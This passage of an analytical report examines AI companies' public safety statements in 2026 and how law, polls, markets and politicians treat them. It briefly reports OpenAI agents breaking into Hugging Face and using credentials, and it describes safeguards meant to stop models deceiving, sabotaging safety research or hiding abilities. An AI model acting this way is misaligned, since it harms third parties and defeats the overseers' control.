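| Altman and Brockman's commitment not to build superintelligence at the cost of human control | Perhaps | Breaking a promise later does not make it a false statement, but never having meant to keep it might |
| OpenAI's statement that it was not optimizing Sora for time spent | No | It has nothing to do with catastrophic risk |

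Only California's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million while the bill was under discussion. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The penalty clause mentions only large developers, so a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million is subject to the ban but not the fine.

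Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The public has no right to see these summaries, so only officials can compare them with essays by a company's leaders. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the full text for five years, which gives the attorney general time to ask for it.

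The law's computing threshold is a weak point. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with fewer operations, the ban will not cover what they say about those models. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

### OpenAI's "ambiguous" framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Altman said it was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. The allegation could become the law's first test, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). At that risk level, the framework calls for special safeguards to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.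 The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed the model lacked this ability, but admitted it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the safety report published with the model had clarified it. Nathan Calvin, the campaigner who later criticised Anthropic's compliance framework, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release, and that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

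The good-faith exception would be of limited help to OpenAI because it covers misleading statements, not failure to comply with a framework, which is a separate violation. If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI broke the law even if it had honestly read it differently. A court would have to decide what the framework meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, and there is a good argument for treating safety frameworks the same way, because otherwise a company would gain by writing them vaguely. OpenAI also used its safety report to settle the framework's meaning, but if a company can reinterpret its framework on the day it releases a model, it can change its obligations without publishing an amended framework and justifying the change.

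California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has not announced any action over the model. His office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought a breach would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a company: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

### A break-in below the threshold

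The attack on Hugging Face in July exposed another limit of SB 53. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the threshold. This is unsurprising given the law's wording. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. If a model deceives the developer to get round its controls, the developer has to report this only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to the California Assembly analysis.

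This also weakens the ban on misleading statements. Officials can compare an incident report with a company's assurances, and a company that need not report a near miss can more easily keep describing its controls as sound. OpenAI had once opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It recommends making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

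Officials have since turned to other laws. Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. The California Department of Justice's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), refers broadly to the industry's compliance with "California laws". Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a 17-page demand for information under the state's law on deceptive trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The demand covers every incident in which an OpenAI model used credentials on a public service or broke into a computer. General consumer law doesn't require 50 victims or $1 billion of damage, so it can apply to ordinary assurances about safety that SB 53 doesn't cover. Neither investigation has established that OpenAI misled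 anyone.

### What New York adds in January

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with two other state laws, California's and Illinois's, that concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the Act will require frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, and California's rules for large developers use the same revenue threshold.

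New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Its attorney general will be able to sue over false statements, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York may therefore pursue a complaint like the Midas Project's even if California's attorney general decides not to. The state is also creating an office within its financial regulator to oversee the developers.

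Neither state tells a company how safe its models must be or how fast it may improve them. A developer could publish a framework with very weak precautions, follow it exactly, describe it accurately and still comply with both laws.

### When does public agreement become a deal?

A company's statements can expose it to antitrust claims even when they are true and sincere. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they allege that the companies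 made an illegal deal in public, mostly on the day of the essay, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis all replied in agreement.

Four companies may lawfully hold the same opinion, and even do the same thing, if each decides for itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and that parallel behaviour alone is not enough. But an agreement need not be secret or written down. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which listed all eight as recipients and asked them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors did so. Although nobody proved that they had discussed it among themselves, the Court found a conspiracy because each knew that the plan depended on joint action and took part in it.

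Amodei's essay resembles that letter in some ways. He proposed that frontier companies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and his rivals could all see one another's replies. But the distributors had carried out the plan, whereas none of the four companies had announced that it was slowing down because of the essay when the subscribers sued. Altman had committed only to admitting embedded evaluators, which does not restrain trade, and Musk and Hassabis had committed to nothing. No one had proposed a specific rate of progress, so it is hard to say what rate they had agreed to.

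The plaintiffs say a deal that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" makes subscriptions worth less. The theory is reasonable as economics. If only one company slows down, its customers can switch to a rival, but if all four slow down together, customers have nowhere better to go. If the deal took $1 a month off the value of ten million subscriptions, to use invented numbers, the loss would be $120 million over a year, which antitrust law would triple to $360 million. The loss would be hard to prove because the plaintiffs would have to show how good the models would have been without the deal, in a year when METR found that at least one of the defendants was improving its models faster than before.

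The companies may ask the government to slow them down. Under a doctrine named after *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors can lobby together for a law even if they want to hurt their competition. The doctrine therefore protects the employees' July statement, because its signatories asked the US government for help. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law.

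The protection for lobbying does not cover companies that restrain trade themselves while they lobby. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers were free to lobby for higher fees, but not to boycott the work together to get them. By the same reasoning, AI companies can jointly ask for a legal limit on the speed of development, but they would risk violating antitrust law if they jointly observed one before it became law.

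Good intentions are a weak defence for an agreement to limit competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an argument by the National Society of Professional Engineers that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, unsafe buildings. The court held that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful, which is close to the view of people who warn of a race to build AI. Courts give companies more room to set common technical standards, so an agreement on how to test models would be much easier to defend than one on how quickly to improve them.

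Amodei had seen the problem and wrote in his essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". His request is some evidence against the plaintiffs, since people who have already struck a deal don't usually ask in public for permission to start talking. Altman replied that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation". He was talking about the work of giving people confidence in companies' safety, much of which a company can do alone, but out of context he seems to be planning to go ahead with the slowdown regardless. He was right that evaluators and tests don't have to wait, but probably wrong if he also meant limits on pace.

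The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, accepts that AI could be dangerous. He said it "could kill us all" if powerful companies control safety through private, self-serving agreements. His complaint, like Karpf's, is about who sets the limits.

As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling or of a formal defence by the companies. Anthropic's training delay, announced ten weeks after the suit, probably doesn't help the plaintiffs, because Anthropic said it was acting alone. Rivals can also lawfully copy the delay if there is no understanding between them. Amodei's Race to the Top is therefore legally safer than the common limits he asked for in September, though it depends on rivals choosing to follow.

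### Musk's case against OpenAI

The best-known attempt to enforce an AI company's early statements of purpose ended without a ruling on what those statements required. Elon Musk gave $38 million to help start OpenAI as a non-profit. He sued in August 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had broken their promise about what the organisation would be and had enriched themselves by building a for-profit business. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. Someone who accepts a donation for a particular charitable purpose may have a legal duty to use it for that purpose. Musk sought $150 billion in damages, according to Finet.

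On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they stopped at the first question on the verdict form because they found that he had sued too late. He had three years to sue, and Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reports that the jury thought he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes her as saying that "there's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding".

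OpenAI won, but the court found neither that it had kept its founding promises nor that they were too vague to bind it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also left open whether Microsoft had helped in any breach, and whether Musk had forfeited his claim by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival company. The case shows how a time limit on suing favours a company that changes gradually. The first steps away from a founding purpose may look too small to sue over, and by the time the change is obvious, a donor who noticed them may have run out of time.

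Attorneys general are in a better position than donors because they supervise charities on the public's behalf, and California's has ten years to sue over a charitable trust. In September 2025, while reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* called on California's attorney general to go further by investigating OpenAI and suing to protect its charitable assets.

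Instead, Bonta cleared the restructuring in return for a binding agreement. Its terms include an internal committee that reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites reporting by POLITICO. A court could more easily determine whether a committee had reviewed a model than whether OpenAI had benefited humanity. Bonta could seek these terms because OpenAI needed his approval. Anthropic and Google were never charities, so he has no similar power over their founding statements.

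### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's new official name for AI is "Super Intelligence"). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The text mentions future "laws or regulations" but doesn't specify any. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

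The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force.

| Deadline | What each company should have |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An internal team that monitors the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | An external auditor that does the same |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls |
| January 2027 | Arrangements for reviews by its board |

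The accord carries no penalties for companies that miss its deadlines, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of it as "nonbinding". The dates still make compliance easier to judge than it was under the White House commitments of 2023, because anyone can ask on New Year's Day whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to find out whether the auditor has seen enough to be useful. The accord also doesn't limit the pace of development, so all six companies could meet every deadline while improving their models as fast as they can.

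A voluntary promise can gain some legal force later if the company makes claims about having kept it. A company that missed the December deadline would have broken a promise that no court enforces, but if it then announced that an auditor was monitoring its models, it would have made a false statement of fact. In California, that statement could violate SB 53 because it concerns how the company manages catastrophic risk. If the company were Anthropic, its shareholders might also sue. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated breaking a published privacy policy as deceptive, and could apply the same reasoning to safety. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the commission's chairman is one of the task force's two heads, so he should at least know what the companies promised.

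### Reasons to say less

A company can reduce its liability for false assurances by telling the truth or by saying less. SB 53 limits the second option for large developers by requiring them to publish summaries of their risk assessments, including the results, whenever they release a new frontier model. But they can still promise as little as possible. Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance framework, which is binding, is weaker than its scaling policy. One would expect such a difference if every specific promise in the binding document is a possible violation. A legislature that wants more ambitious frameworks may have to specify what goes into them, because requiring companies to follow whatever they write gives them a reason to write less.

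SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a large company, so it is unlikely to stop one from speaking publicly and won't do much to keep its statements honest. Companies have more to fear from antitrust damages and shareholders' suits. Anthropic has already told investors that people may use its public statements about AI's risks against it in court.

Staff may also become more careful about what they write down. Alabama's attorney general wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety concern. The names would help establish what the company knew when it gave its assurances, but an engineer who expects to be listed might not raise the next concern. SB 53, by contrast, encourages reporting by protecting employees who tell the authorities or certain people inside the company about catastrophic dangers. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the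 risk of critical incidents, and it does not mention posts on X like Jacob Coxon's.

The law is most likely to discourage candour about conditional promises. An offer to slow down if three named competitors do the same is useful to those competitors, but an antitrust plaintiff could cite it as an invitation to collude. A lawyer would advise the company either to slow down alone, which it may not want to do, or to keep quiet. The company can more safely make the offer to the government by supporting a law that would slow all four companies, but then its rivals have nothing to accept until Congress acts.

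## How do the public, investors and politicians respond to the warnings?

Whether Congress limits the pace of AI development depends partly on how voters and politicians interpret the companies' warnings. People can agree that AI is dangerous without trusting the executives who warn them about it, so a poll that measures agreement is weak evidence of trust.

### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

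Critics such as Emily Bender say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI already does. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them more.

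*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, counts this as evidence against the idea that individuals are easily distracted. It adds that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. This is a large gap, because people answering a survey can worry about two things at once, while a Senate committee with limited time has to choose between them. Bender could therefore be right that the warnings distract politicians, even if she is wrong that they distract voters.

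In September 2026, after a summer of warnings, Americans had significant concerns about AI threatening humans but were still much more worried about humans using it to harm one another. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) quotes this reading of Quinnipiac University's latest poll from Brian O'Neill, a dean there.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

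Hoes and Gilardi did not vary the speaker, and the classic experiments that did are much older and concern other subjects. In 1951 the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. Across all topics, a net 23% of students moved towards an article's view when its source was credible, and 7% when it was not. Four weeks later the difference had vanished, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. If AI warnings work the same way, distrust of Amodei would have reduced his essay's effect most in the week he published it.

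A speaker people distrust can still persuade them by arguing against his own interests. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal who wanted prosecutors to have less power convinced hardly anyone, but one who wanted them to have more power was very persuasive. Similarly, an AI executive who asks for regulation may persuade people who think it will cost his company money, but not those who suspect marketing or regulatory capture.

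To test this for AI, researchers could show people the same one-paragraph warning, attributed at random to Amodei, an academic, a government official or nobody. They would need to ask separately whether the warning is true, whether the speaker is trustworthy and whether the speaker means it. They would also need about 1,250 people for each version, as many as some national polls interview in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% believing one version and 70% believing another.

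### Support for slowing down

Most Americans wanted caution before the companies asked for it. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reports a survey from December 2025, a month before Amodei called a substantial slowdown untenable. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) covers a poll from May, and the non-profit Just Capital published its own poll in August in *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Several pollsters asked about the subject in the two weeks or so after Amodei's essay of 12 September. Their results appear in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026), in Claims Journal, and in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

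| Poll | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | December 2025 | Registered voters | 8 in 10 preferred careful development; 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China |
| Economist/YouGov | May 2026 | Americans | 71% said AI was moving too fast |
| Just Capital | August 2026 | Americans | 72% supported pausing or slowing so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully |
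| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults, ±3 points | 55% said slowing down would be good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | Nearly 8 in 10 favoured slowing or stopping to understand the risks better |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults, ±2.9 points | 64% said AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly |

In the table, the share who think AI is moving too fast was 71% before the essay and 64% after it, but this may not reflect a change in opinion. YouGov and AP-NORC recruit people differently, and small differences in the question or the possible answers can easily move a result by several points. The 55% in the Reuters/Ipsos poll looks like an outlier mainly because about a third of respondents were unsure or did not answer. Among those who gave an opinion, 81% thought slowing down would be good, which is close to Quinnipiac's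 figure.

Two polls made people choose between caution and speed. In December 2025 Fox found that voters favoured caution by about 80 to 20. In September 2026, according to Lange, 73% told Reuters/Ipsos that it was more important for the United States to develop AI "safely and responsibly" than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. The wording of both questions favours caution, since few people will tell a pollster that they oppose acting responsibly. Still, the balance of opinion barely moved between the two polls, although in that time Amodei changed his mind, more than a thousand employees signed a joint statement, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The public's wish for caution evidently did not come from the companies' calls.

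Repeating the same question is a better way to detect change, but the change has to exceed the margin of error. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. If the August sample was about the same size as September's, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points, so the rise could be chance. Even if the rise was real, Jacob Coxon's resignation four days before the essay could have caused it.

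These results also group together people who want different things. Quinnipiac's figure combines slowing with stopping, and Just Capital's combines it with pausing. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) separated slowing from stopping and found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. That is roughly Amodei's position too, but their reasons may be quite unlike his. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. He could favour a slowdown without thinking about a swarm of agents taking over the internet.

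In Just Capital's survey, the people who used AI most often were the most likely to favour pausing or slowing it, at 78%, so unfamiliarity with AI does not explain the support.

### Believing the warning and distrusting the speaker

Claims Journal reports that in a Quinnipiac poll of Americans, 73% were concerned that future AI could pose an existential threat to humanity, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The same people answered both questions, so at least 47% must have shared the worry that these leaders express while distrusting them.

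Believing a warning can be a reason to distrust the person who gives it. If an executive says that his industry's product might kill everyone but keeps building it, the people who believe him are the most likely to think he is irresponsible.

The CNBC/Generation Lab survey of August 2026 asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" (Wilkins, 2026, *Young People Hate AI CEOs*). Nadella was the most trusted of the nine executives named, at 35%. For Altman, 69% chose "don't trust", and for Musk 70%. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three in four don't trust Amodei.

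In the poll, taken at least two weeks before Amodei's September essay, the executive best known for warning about AI did somewhat worse than Altman. His warnings may have reduced trust in him, but he is also much less famous than Altman or Musk, and people who have never heard of him are unlikely to say they trust him. The question was also about conduct, so a respondent could accept everything Amodei says about the danger and still doubt that he would act responsibly.

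Other pollsters asked even broader questions. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. On 13 November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the leaders of major AI companies as a group. Respondents may have been thinking of Musk's politics or Mark Zuckerberg's social networks.

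None of these figures measures whether people think the warnings are sincere. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, but a person could have that worry whether they believe the warnings or think they are a publicity stunt. All of these polls came before Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November, so they cannot show whether a company gains trust by acting on its own warning.

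### Asking about the actual words

Pollsters have occasionally asked the public about a specific warning. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an event at Harvard, compares surveys that used the exact wording of the 2023 extinction statement, which Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed. The gap is too large to be chance, but the two groups answered in different years and differ in age, education and much else. The 70% figure shows only that voters agreed with the statement, and many of them might have agreed whoever had signed it.

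The Reuters/Ipsos poll came closest to measuring the public's response to the statements of September 2026. According to Lange, 69% of respondents had kept up with reports that the leading developers wanted slower progress, more oversight and safety standards. Few can have read Amodei's 3,800-word essay, so most were reacting to coverage, which often overstated what he had asked for. A comparison of people who did and did not follow the news would not reveal the coverage's effect, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to follow stories about it.

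### What share prices can show

Investors had no simple way to trade on the September essay. Anthropic and OpenAI were still private companies, so the closest publicly traded shares were those of Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX. Amodei published the essay on a Saturday, and President Trump rejected a slowdown before American markets opened on Monday. Trump attacked the idea again online that Monday. *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (Boak, 2026) reports that Microsoft published a code of conduct the same day, meant to keep humans in control of AI. A change in Microsoft's share price on Monday could therefore have been a response to the essay, Trump's remarks or the code of conduct.

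Economists try to isolate the effect of an announcement on a share price by subtracting the movement they would expect from the market as a whole, then comparing the remainder with the share's usual unexplained movements. Suppose those movements have a standard deviation of 2% a day, and the share falls 2% more than expected after an essay. A movement at least that large, up or down, happens on about one day in three without any essay. The test is weaker still for Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, so even a serious blow to its AI models might hardly affect its share price.

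Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's November essay, much more than most daily movements. But they had traded on only six days before then, too few to show what a normal daily movement is for them. The rise also doesn't show what investors were thinking. They might have admired the delay, or concluded that six weeks would do the company very little harm. Investors who thought Anthropic was insincere and expected it to carry on much as before would also have had no reason to sell.

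Private valuations are even less useful for measuring the effect of one essay, because a private company gets a new price only when it sells shares. Anthropic's business also grew quickly between its June valuation and its public offering in November. Buyers put a record sum into that offering about ten weeks after the September essay, so Amodei's warnings had not frightened them away, but nobody knows what they would have paid without the warnings.

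### Trump and the "hoax"

Within two days of the calls for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, and called the people who wanted to slow it down a negative force (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On Monday he called AI risk a hoax and asked why AI bosses would ever want to be regulated (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). Boak quotes him as describing efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy" and saying that the only guardrail it needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

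The president's posts are as hard to reconcile as any company's statements. If the risk is a hoax, AI needs no guardrail from a president or anyone else, yet he also wrote that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The most charitable reading is that he thinks the danger is real but small enough for a president to handle case by case, without new laws. That would fit his government's June order restricting access to Fable 5 and the voluntary accord he signed with the companies two weeks after the posts.

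Trump's better argument concerns China. Ortutay and Sanders report that he opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. Amodei shares that fear, and has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. He concludes that the United States should use its lead to take more care, while Trump concludes that it should not risk the lead at all. The public seems to want both to slow down and to stay ahead. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China, so at least 45% must have agreed with that and also favoured slowing or stopping AI.

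In the 1966 experiment, people believed the criminal because he was arguing against his own interests. When Trump asks why the bosses want regulation, he also assumes that they are arguing against their companies' interests, but this makes him suspicious of them. Other critics have suggested possible motives, such as burdening smaller competitors, but anyone who accepts those motives can no longer assume that regulation would hurt the companies that asked for it.

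### Sanders, Bannon and the voters

Lange names both Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, among those who called for federal action on AI. The two agree on very little, but both can use the warning in Amodei's essay without trusting him. They can treat it as a confession, which people tend to believe even from someone they dislike. Sanders, who has long attacked the power of technology billionaires, can argue that if even the owners say the product is dangerous, the government should not leave it to them. Trump saw the same essay as part of a campaign against AI, and the subscribers who sued the companies took it as the start of an illegal deal.

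Amodei's essay probably changed few politicians' minds. Sanders had called in December 2025 for a halt to building new data centres, nine months before Amodei asked for slower progress, and Trump had made rapid AI development central to his economic plans since returning to office.

Trump's position is unpopular, even in his own party. Labow reports that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats think AI is developing too fast. Only 31% of adults approve of how he is dealing with AI, though many of the rest may disapprove of Trump in general. Democrats have not gained much from this. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% said they trusted neither to do a good job.

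Candidates of both parties campaigned against the expansion of AI before the November elections, according to Claims Journal, but largely over jobs and data centres, which many voters blame for rising electricity prices. The share of Americans who would oppose a new data centre in their community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September. This is a bigger change than Reuters/Ipsos found in views of AI's effect on society, and voters can act on data centres locally. If enough communities refuse them and companies cannot build elsewhere, a shortage of computing power will slow AI development, regardless of what people think of Amodei's warnings.
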